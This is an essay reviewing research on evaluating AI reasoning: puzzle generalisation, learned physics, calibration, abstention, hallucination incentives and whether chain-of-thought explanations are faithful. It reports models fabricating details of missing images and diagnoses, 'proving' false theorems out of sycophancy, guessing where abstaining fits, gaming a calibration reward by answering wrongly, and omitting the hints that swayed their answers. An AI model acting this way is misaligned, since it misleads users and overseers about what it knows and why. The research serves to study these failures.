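A puzzle solver can get one grid right with a wrong rule, as o3 often did on ConceptARC, but it is harder to get ten right with the same wrong rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that generates such puzzles and used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each task shows three examples of a rule and then gives ten test inputs, which can differ in ways that don't affect the rule, such as the arrangement of the objects.

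Anyone can download the models tested. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48 per cent of the test inputs. But it solved all ten inputs in only 23.17 per cent of the tasks, and none in about 7 per cent.

If each input were a separate gamble with a 63.48 per cent chance of success, the chance of ten successes in a row would be

0.6348<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.011,

or about 1 per cent. The model did this about twenty times as often. It also failed all ten inputs far more often than separate gambles would allow, which is about once in 24,000 tasks. Its successes therefore cluster by task. Some of the clustering arises because certain concepts are harder, as the model scored 83 per cent on finding centres and 33 per cent on counting. But if we repeat the calculation with a separate success rate for each concept, the expected share of perfect tasks rises only to about 4 per cent. Most of the clustering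 must come from differences between tasks that share a concept.

This is what we would expect from a solver that finds a rule for some tasks and applies it repeatedly. But if the model either applied the right rule perfectly or failed completely on each task, it would have a perfect score on 63 per cent of the tasks, and its actual figure is far lower. Perhaps it finds the right rule but sometimes makes mistakes in applying it. If it had the right rule for 70 per cent of the tasks, got nine in ten grids right on those, and got none right on the rest, it would solve 63 per cent of the inputs and have a perfect score on about 24 per cent of the tasks. Those figures match the model's results almost exactly.

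But such a solver would get at least one input right in only 70 per cent of the tasks, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 93 per cent. So in many tasks it got some inputs right without a reliable method for the whole set. It may have had a rule that covers only some cases, or a different rule for each input. It may also have made more slips on the harder tasks. Scores alone can't separate these possibilities, but asking for the rule along with each answer might.

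Faulty puzzles probably do not explain the low share of perfect scores. Mondorf and colleagues checked every task by hand and corrected the 6.2 per cent that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Between them, the models also solved all ten inputs for more than two-thirds of the tasks. But three examples may be very little to learn from. A small network trained only on these puzzles scored perfectly on 2 per cent of the tasks when it learned from three examples of each, and on 58.3 per cent with 24.

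Mondorf and colleagues also studied how Qwen3.5-27B represents the tasks internally, by recording the network's activity just after it had read the third example and measuring how similar the activity was for different tasks. In each comparison, two tasks applied the same operation to objects, such as recolouring them, and a third applied a different one. At the layer where the effect was strongest, the activity for the first task was closer to the second than to the third in 73.4 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. The figure was still 71.6 per cent when they compared only tasks whose grids looked alike. For tasks that shared a ConceptARC concept, such as "inside and outside", it was 64.5 per cent. So the model seems to group puzzles by what happens to the objects more than by the concept the designers intended. The researchers say they have not shown that the model relies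 on this grouping when it answers.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and Newton could also say what force kept it in orbit. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits will also learn the force behind them. They trained a fairly small network only on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict a planet's next position extremely well, even in solar systems it had not seen.

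To find out what the network had learned, the researchers tested how it generalised from a few examples. Newton's mechanics describes an orbit by its state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The researchers invented 100 quantities that depend only on this state. For each quantity, they trained a copy of the network further on 100 examples and had it predict the rest. If the network already organised orbits by their states, it should treat orbits in similar states alike. For comparison, they did the same with a simple model, the "oracle", which received the states directly.

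The idea is easiest to see when there are only a few possible states and the invented quantity is either 0 or 1. Vafa and colleagues then compute two scores. Apart from a rescaling, they are

*R* = the probability of the same prediction for two inputs in the same state, and

*D* = the probability of different predictions for two inputs in different states.

These correspond to the two kinds of change an examiner has to try. A network that always predicts 1 gets a perfect *R* and a *D* of zero.

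The orbit network did poorly. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

*F* = *G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. They used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't mention distance at all. From the oracle's predictions, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

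Networks trained on the board game Othello predicted moves that were nearly all legal. But when Vafa and colleagues trained one of them to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places while still getting the set of legal moves right. This suggests that the network predicted well despite a poor grasp of the board because it had learned only as much about the board as the prediction task required.

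A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network couldn't work out the strength of the force on the planet from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave it two force values for each test orbit. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the network still produced a nonsensical law.

A more serious doubt about the probe is that its scores can miss useful knowledge. A transformer (the usual design for language models) trained on the game Othello scored 0.70 on *R* and 0.62 on *D*, while one without that training did better, scoring 0.71 and 0.84. Yet when both learned to say which player had more pieces on the board, the network trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the other 75.4 per cent. Across the networks that Vafa and colleagues compared, though, better scores did go with better learning.

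The result is also weak evidence about systems that have read physics books. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling the orbit network a "foundation model", a term for large systems usable for many purposes. Vafa and colleagues did run a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked for the remaining numbers. Multiplying each given number by the squared distance from the sun produces about the same result every time, so anyone who tried this could have worked out the rest. Most of the models' answers were poor. The models seem not to have recognised that Newton's law applied, though all of them could have recited it.

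Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the design of the orbit network. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that symbol 3,000 is next to symbol 3,001. It learned only roughly how close the symbols were to one another, and without accurate distances it could not have calculated a force. They therefore gave their own networks ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

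What these networks learned depended on how much of the orbit they could see. With 100 past positions, Liu and colleagues could read the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two past positions it was the other way round. A short calculation suggests why. If a planet kept its velocity, its next position would be twice the present one minus the previous one. In fact it is approximately

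next = 2 × present − previous + (time step)<sup>2</sup> × acceleration,

and the acceleration comes from the sun's pull. A network that sees only two positions has to work out something very close to the force, because nothing else is missing.

The networks that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked them over the Newtonian networks. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian networks to work better in unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation. All the suns in their data had the same mass, so they didn't test whether a network could learn how force depends on mass. They also didn't repeat the test that the original network had failed, which required using the force in a new task.

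Researchers have moved towards building some structure into models. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call the orbit study the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They conclude that developers must encourage explanatory knowledge during training, because nobody can later extract it from a model that never learned it. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) similarly finds that current training methods for models of an environment fail to recover how the environment works. In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026), models without built-in structure often failed when the researchers changed a physical parameter. Models with a little general physics built in, such as a way for a system to lose energy, handled changes that equally flexible models without it could not.

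### Questions about causes

Researchers can also describe a small causal system in words and ask a language model questions about it. A good question would be whether to recommend the imaginary drug that most takers survive but that would kill more people than it saved if everyone took it. A model that only compares survival rates will recommend it.

*CLadder* (2023), by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, contains about 10,000 questions of this sort, covering all three of Pearl's levels. A program generates each question from a causal diagram and calculates the right answer. Some of the stories use invented words or contradict common sense, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about topics such as smoking and cancer. GPT-4 answered about 62 per cent correctly, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. It reached about 70 per cent when the prompt led it through identifying the diagram,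 choosing a formula and calculating.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures are no guide to what current reasoning models can do. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can work out what the relevant causes are, as a doctor with a puzzling patient has to. The question states which variables affect which and gives the probabilities, so the model only has to recognise the type of problem and calculate.

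### What a failed test can mean

Changing only one thing about a problem is surprisingly hard. Adding discs to the Tower of Hanoi also lengthens the answer, and switching arithmetic to a new base also takes a model away from the sums it has practised. When accuracy drops, any of these side effects could be responsible. An examiner can try to separate them, for example by asking only for the next three moves from the middle of a twelve-disc game, which would keep the size of the puzzle but remove the long answer. Format can matter as much as length. Mondorf and colleagues suspect that models did badly at counting partly because the new tasks show the count as stripes drawn over the grid, which may be unfamiliar.

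A pass is also hard to interpret, because changed problems end up in training data like any others. The models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54 per cent on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31 per cent on the new tasks. The new tasks may be harder, but the models may also have seen the old ones in training. Shojaee and colleagues found a similar sign of prior exposure in a mathematics competition for American school students. Models did worse on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 exams, although people had done better on the 2025 ones.

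ConceptARC-100 is now public as well. Its generator can produce fresh tasks, which protects against models that have memorised particular grids. But developers could still train a model on thousands of tasks from the same generator, and the model might learn the generator's patterns. Testing it would then require a different kind of task, just as a pupil who has drilled base nine for a month would need to be tested in another base, such as eleven.

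## Knowing what would make an answer wrong

Someone reads a thermometer on a garden wall and says it is 24 degrees outside. We could ask how the temperature would change if the wind turned north, which is a what-if question about the weather. We could also ask what would make the answer wrong, and a good reply would be that the sun has been shining on the thermometer all morning. That is a failure condition, which concerns the connection between the weather and the answer.

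A meteorologist might answer the what-if question well without knowing that the thermometer hangs in the sun, while a gardener might know about the thermometer but nothing about the wind. Researchers who change the numbers or rules in a problem learn whether a system's answers change as they should, but not whether the system can tell when to distrust them.

In mathematics, one observation often answers both questions. When Cara remarks that the test for 3 fails in base 8, she identifies both what would change if people counted in eights and when Ben's method would not work.

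### Tracking the truth

In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge requires a sensitive belief, meaning one you would not hold if it were false. Suppose a thermometer is stuck at 24 and the temperature happens to be 24. Someone who reads it has a true belief but would believe the same thing if it were freezing, so the belief isn't sensitive. Nozick added that you must also keep believing it in slightly different circumstances where it is still true. In his terms, a belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth.

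The method matters too. In one of Nozick's examples, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was fine to spare her feelings, and she would believe them. Nozick says we should keep her method fixed. She formed her belief by looking at him, and she would have noticed by looking if he were ill.

Other philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Pritchard, prefer a condition called safety. A belief is safe if you could not easily have formed it in the same way and been wrong. Nero's belief about the breaker box was unsafe because he could easily have asked one of the people dressed up for the costume party.

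Sosa describes someone who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and believes it will soon be in the basement. If the bag snagged on the way, they would still believe this, so the belief isn't sensitive. But bags hardly ever snag, so the belief is safe, and most people would say the person knows where the bag is going.

This person can also say what would make the belief wrong, a snag, but would still hold the belief if one occurred. Ben's answers about divisibility by 3 track the truth as long as he adds correctly in base ten, but he can't say when the method would fail. Having a belief that tracks the truth is different from being able to say when it would stop doing so. Ben needs no help while conditions stay normal, but the person at the chute can do something about abnormal ones, such as ringing the caretaker.

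### Defeaters and severe tests

If you know a failure condition, you know what new information should make you reconsider an answer. Philosophers call information that removes the justification for a belief a defeater. John Pollock distinguished two kinds. Suppose a wall looks red, so you believe it is red. If the painter says she painted it white, you have a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the belief is false. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on the wall, you have an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so, since a white wall would look the same.

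Undercutting defeaters are easier to miss because they aren't about the answer itself. Someone who didn't know that coloured light changes how things look could hear about the lamp and still believe the wall was red.

Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if it can be refuted. Einstein's general relativity predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers could have refuted it during the eclipse of 1919. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Adler could say that a man who drowns a child needs to prove he dares to commit a crime, and that a man who dies trying to save one needs to prove he dares to attempt a rescue. Because the theory fits any behaviour, its believers can't say what would show it was wrong.

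The philosopher Deborah Mayo applies a similar idea to individual tests. On her account, passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. She calls such a test severe, and how severe it is depends on the flaw. The fifty questions about divisibility are a very severe test against guessing, because a student who tossed a coin for each one would get them all right about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts. They have no severity against memorisation, since Ada was certain to pass.

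### Answers that could not have been false

Sensitivity and safety are poor tests of mathematical beliefs. 471 is divisible by 3 in every possible situation, so we can't ask what Cara would believe in a situation where it wasn't. If Ben accepted a theorem because a coin landed heads, his belief would still count as safe, because the theorem couldn't easily have been false. One repair is to check whether the same method would also lead to false beliefs on similar questions. The coin would soon lead Ben to accept something false about another number, but Cara's proof would not mislead her in this way.

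Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) suggests a better question for theorems, which is what each step of the proof needs. The book describes an imaginary class discussing Leonhard Euler's claim that every solid with flat faces satisfies

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2,

where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, like a rubber sheet. It must then show that *V* − *E* + *F* = 1 for the flat map.

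1. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
2. Take away triangles from the outside, one at a time and in a suitable order. This removes either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face, so again the total stays the same.
3. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the missing face gives 2.

A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 rather than 2. Some of Lakatos's characters want to rule that this is not a proper solid. Others look for the step in the proof that fails. If we remove a face from the outside of the hollow cube, the inner surface is still closed, so we can't stretch it flat. The proof relied on an unstated hypothesis, that the surface of a solid can be stretched flat once a face is removed. The theorem is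 true if we add this hypothesis, and the hollow cube shows that it can fail without it.

Someone who can do this for each step knows what would make the result wrong, even though the corrected theorem could not have been false. Most people don't notice the hidden hypothesis when they first read Cauchy's proof.

### Two calibrated forecasters

People may know how often they are wrong even if they can't say which of their answers are wrong. Their stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often they are right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers they give with 70 per cent confidence should be correct.

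Two forecasters can both be right 90 per cent of the time and perfectly calibrated but have different Brier scores. One always reports 90 per cent confidence. The other reports 100 per cent confidence on 80 per cent of the questions and gets them all right, then reports 50 per cent on the rest and gets half of them right. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

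- First forecaster: 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)<sup>2</sup> + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09
- Second forecaster: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5<sup>2</sup> = 0.05

The second forecaster is more useful because we know which answers to check, but we still don't know why the hard cases are hard. Suppose both forecasters read X-rays, and the difficult images all come from an old portable machine that blurs small fractures. A forecaster who knew this could ask for those images to be retaken. The second forecaster has only a sense of doubt, which may not arise when a new machine makes a different kind of error, so good calibration on one mix of cases doesn't guarantee good calibration on another.

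A system that chooses its own answers can be calibrated and still useless. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0 per cent confidence has no calibration error. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a similar result from rewarding a language model only for the accuracy of its stated confidence. With one such reward, the model's calibration error fell from 0.51 to 0.005 and its Brier score fell to zero, but its share of right answers also fell from 9 per cent to zero. Presumably the training favoured wrong answers because the model could reliably predict that they would be wrong.

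### Models' forecasts of their own success

Language models can partly tell when they are likely to be right. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Researchers could also train models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task, but were less well calibrated there.

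Predicting success on longer tasks seems harder. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a multi-step task. Some models, but not all, became more realistic after failing at earlier tasks. The models chose which tasks to attempt roughly sensibly given their forecasts, so their bad decisions came mainly from bad forecasts. Even an accurate forecast of a 60 per cent chance of success doesn't explain what could go wrong.

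### Questions with something missing

A vet prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give the dog. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a benchmark of more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lack essential facts or have an unclear purpose. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or recent events, or have no known answer. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary test problems. They also included answerable questions, because otherwise a model that always declined would get full marks.

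A reply counts as abstaining if it says "I don't know", expresses doubt or points out what is missing. Models ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost never abstaining on a set of medical questions. Larger models in the Llama family were hardly better than smaller ones. Most surprisingly, two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less often on average than the models they were built from. They often made up the missing facts, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in the chain of thought. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found internal signs that reasoning models detected unsolvable problems, though the models did not say so.

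The 24 per cent comes from only two pairs of models, and the judge model's ratings matched human ratings 88 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, o1 and the other systems in the study are also out of date. But a lack of ability does not easily explain why models expressed doubt in their chain of thought and then gave a confident answer. A carefully written instruction increased abstention, which also suggests that models can detect missing information more often than they report it.

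Missing images give a clearer test, because a system needs no expertise to notice that it has no picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without supplying them. The absence of an image is an undercutting defeater for any description of it. Yet leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time on average. With added instructions that are common in such tests, most models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. When asked repeatedly to diagnose medical images that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, more often than normal results.

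The models also did well on the tests without any images, keeping an average of 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy across four models and six benchmarks. Part of this is luck. On questions with four options, a model that scores 75 per cent with images would keep a third of its score by choosing at random. Some medical questions also include a description of the patient, from which a doctor could make a reasonable guess. High scores are therefore poor evidence that the models use the images, though the result doesn't prove that they ignore images when they have them.

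Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes impossible to tell from genuine ones. Like Hans, it had found a shortcut, using patterns in how people write questions about X-rays.

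Test designers sometimes use an unreliable method to look for such shortcuts: they tell a model that there is no image and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when told to guess than when nobody mentioned that the image was missing, so a question could seem to require the image when it didn't. A better check is to run the same question with and without the image and compare the replies.

### Proofs of false theorems

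A false theorem must break every attempted proof at some step, so a system that checks what each step needs should find the problem. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested this with problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. A language model turned each problem into a plausible but false statement, and a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and improved the results, leaving 501 statements. One original problem asks for all functions that satisfy

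*f*(*xy* + *c*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*)

for very large whole numbers *x* and *y*. Only the function that is always zero works. The false version asks the model to show that another one exists.

GPT-5 offered a proof of the false statement in 28.5 per cent of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 33.1 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1 per cent. Stronger models have replaced all three, so today's rates may be lower. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harder successor, BrokenArXiv, which uses false versions of results from recent research papers and adds new ones every month. A model gets full marks for saying that the statement is false and none for claiming to prove it.

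Being able to solve the original problem helped, but less than we might expect. On problems that ask for a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 47.2 per cent of the false versions when it couldn't solve the original and 20.8 per cent when it could. For Grok 4, the difference was only about four percentage points. A person who had found a correct proof would sometimes miss a small change in the wording too, but nobody has tested people on these problems.

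Petrov and colleagues attribute the false proofs to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user says. When they asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, it tried 97.7 per cent of the time. They take this as evidence that the user's wording, not the model's own view, determines what it tries to prove. The experiment shows that the model's attempts aren't sensitive to the truth in Nozick's sense, but not that the model knew which statement was true, because it may try to prove any statement it is given.

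Some of the failures seem to happen because models don't check whether the problem is correct. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check this before solving the problem, its failure rate fell by 34.4 percentage points. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 55.5 to 32.1 per cent when it repeatedly checked its own work with a warning about false statements, but extra training on good responses lowered it only to 50.9 per cent. When the researchers had two models answer each problem 16 times and picked the answer with the highest or lowest stated confidence, the rate fell by at most 6.4 points.

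The researchers sorted the replies by how much the model had worked out. The best ones disproved the statement and recovered the true theorem, while others only noticed that something was wrong. "I can't prove this" might come from a vague doubt, but a counterexample and a corrected theorem show that the model has found the error. Tests of abstention could likewise check whether a chatbot can identify what information is missing, for example by giving more credit for "How much does your dog weigh?" than for "I don't know".

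### Why guessing pays

Models may answer when they shouldn't partly because of how people grade them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with the same knowledge. Model A answers "I don't know" when it is unsure, and Model B guesses. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, B can only gain by guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. Since developers choose between models and training methods partly by such scores, they end up favouring models that guess.

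OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* first explains how false statements get into a model. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already argued that models that are good at predicting text should sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, even if their training text contains no errors. Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday. A good predictor will spread its probability over the year, so if it writes down a date, the date will nearly always be wrong. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many don't appear at all. If 20 per cent of birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Later training could still teach it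 to decline to answer, which is why the OpenAI paper rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state in each question what a wrong answer costs. An examiner picks a threshold *t*, gives one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and takes away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Someone who is right with probability *p* can expect

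*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs three points, so it pays to answer only if you are more than 75 per cent sure.

Their 2026 paper shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column subtracts one point for each wrong answer, although nobody told the models about the penalty.

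| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, though it gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini also gives more wrong answers than right ones, so under this penalty even it would score higher by answering no questions. But when the researchers told both models to always guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

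The differences appear to persist in models released in 2026. Live in the Future reports secondhand figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis that show GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answering about 57 per cent of factual questions correctly. On the questions they didn't get right, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer instead of declining 86 per cent of the time, Gemini 50 per cent and Claude 36 per cent.

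Kalai and colleagues also tested models on questions that stated the penalty for a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all declined more often as the penalty rose, but they still answered so often that, with a penalty of three or nine points, each scored worse than a model that never answered. Grading by accuracy discourages caution. When Gemini answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed, its ordinary accuracy fell from 71 to 61 per cent, but its score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 when the question stated a penalty of one point.

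Experiments on training fit the argument that benchmarks cause the guessing, though none of this evidence proves it. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one open model through its training and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made it worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that giving models some reward for "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) agrees that common benchmarks reward guessing, but argues that new scoring rules would remove only some of the causes and that developers must also train models to be honest. Kalai and colleagues note that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so models must also learn to judge the stakes.

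A stronger objection is that a model may abstain without weighing how likely it is to be right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave small open models the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 per cent. But with this line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent barely changed that share. Without the line, some models declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stays the same. They barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. The larger models in the SimpleQA experiment did respond to it, so this may be a weakness of small models. Still, Moon's results show that a high rate of abstention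 can be a reaction to the wording of the prompt.

Moon also tried having a program outside the model decide, allowing an answer only if the model's corrected confidence was above the threshold. This worked well at a threshold of 50 per cent when Moon had based the correction on the same questions. But when Moon based the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the program did worse at a 75 per cent threshold than simply giving the models the option to say "I abstain". The correction was based only on how often the models had been right at each level of confidence, not on what had made the questions hard.

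## Whether a system's stated reasons are its actual reasons

The simplest way to find out what a system's answer depends on is to ask it, but the reason it gives may not be the one it used. Suppose we ask Ada, who has memorised the answers up to 200, why 171 is divisible by 3. She repeats something she once overheard, that its digits add up to 9. This correctly explains why 171 is divisible by 3, but not why Ada said so, since she never added the digits. Another student says that 153 is divisible by 3 because it ends in 3. His reason is wrong, since 13 also ends in 3 and isn't divisible by 3, but it accurately describes how he got his answer.

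An explanation can therefore be correct about the subject but wrong about how someone reached the answer, or the reverse. AI researchers use the term self-explanation for a system's own account of why it gave an answer. A self-explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what produced the answer.

Ada's explanation is better for learning about divisibility, but it is misleading if we want to know when each student will go wrong, because it suggests that she could manage 471. We can see from the other student's explanation that we should try him on 13.

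*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a language model doing much the same as Ada. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the sum, while another found that it must end in 5, because 6 + 9 does. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and add the tens. The training text contains many explanations of that method. The model seems to have learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

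### How well people know their own reasons

People also misreport how they reached a decision. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

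In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name a detergent, and those who had learned this pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight word pairs of this kind, the share of such answers rose on average from 10 to 20 per cent. Hardly any students mentioned the word pairs as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

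Nisbett and Wilson think that people infer what influences them from general beliefs about what usually influences people, rather than observing it. Their best evidence is an experiment with an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Students who read the extract without a description of a baby's messy crib found it just as moving as those who read it with the description. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. They could only have been guessing, so the students who had read it may have been guessing too.

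If this is right, people will report their reasons correctly when the real cause is obvious. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments don't show how often people are wrong in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tests the wrong thing, because introspection is about the process of deciding, not its causes. A shopper might correctly report comparing the fabrics without knowing what determined the result.

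People report their reasons much more accurately for more ordinary choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality, then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 in one version of the study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For choices between films, it was 0.57.

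Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did. So people seem to know something about their own choices that they can't get from general beliefs or from watching their own behavior. The two sets of results are compatible, because people accept kitchen quality as a reason for renting a home but don't think of being on the right as a reason for buying stockings.

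### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can give a language model something like the stocking test by adding a hint to a question. For example, they might ask whether 471 is divisible by 3 and add, "I think the answer is no, but I'd like your opinion." If the model says yes without the remark and no with it, the remark probably changed the answer, and a faithful explanation would mention the remark.

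Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models often leave out the real reasons for their answers. When something in the prompt changed a model's answer, the model gave plausible reasons for the new answer and almost never mentioned what had swayed it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

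The rest of the chain can still be true when it omits something. The model may have used everything it wrote about and left out only the remark that decided its answer. The test also reveals only the influences that the researchers planted.

An answer can change for reasons other than the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, and that the same question can get different answers on different runs. Researchers therefore need to ask each question several times and compare the effect of the hint with that of a harmless change.

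### Whether the written steps do any work

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain could be what produces the answer. Researchers have tested whether it does. Quanta Magazine reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model the laboratory trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. A 2024 study from New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain. A 2025 study of open reasoning models found that 30 to 60 per cent of their steps had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

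Kambhampati compares a chain of thought to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter. This would explain the dots and the swapped chains. But the dots worked only under the right conditions, and they show that a chain of thought can be meaningless, not that ordinary chains are. The steps with little effect are even weaker evidence, because someone who checks a sum twice also writes down steps that could be removed without changing the answer, and those steps are still an honest record of the work.

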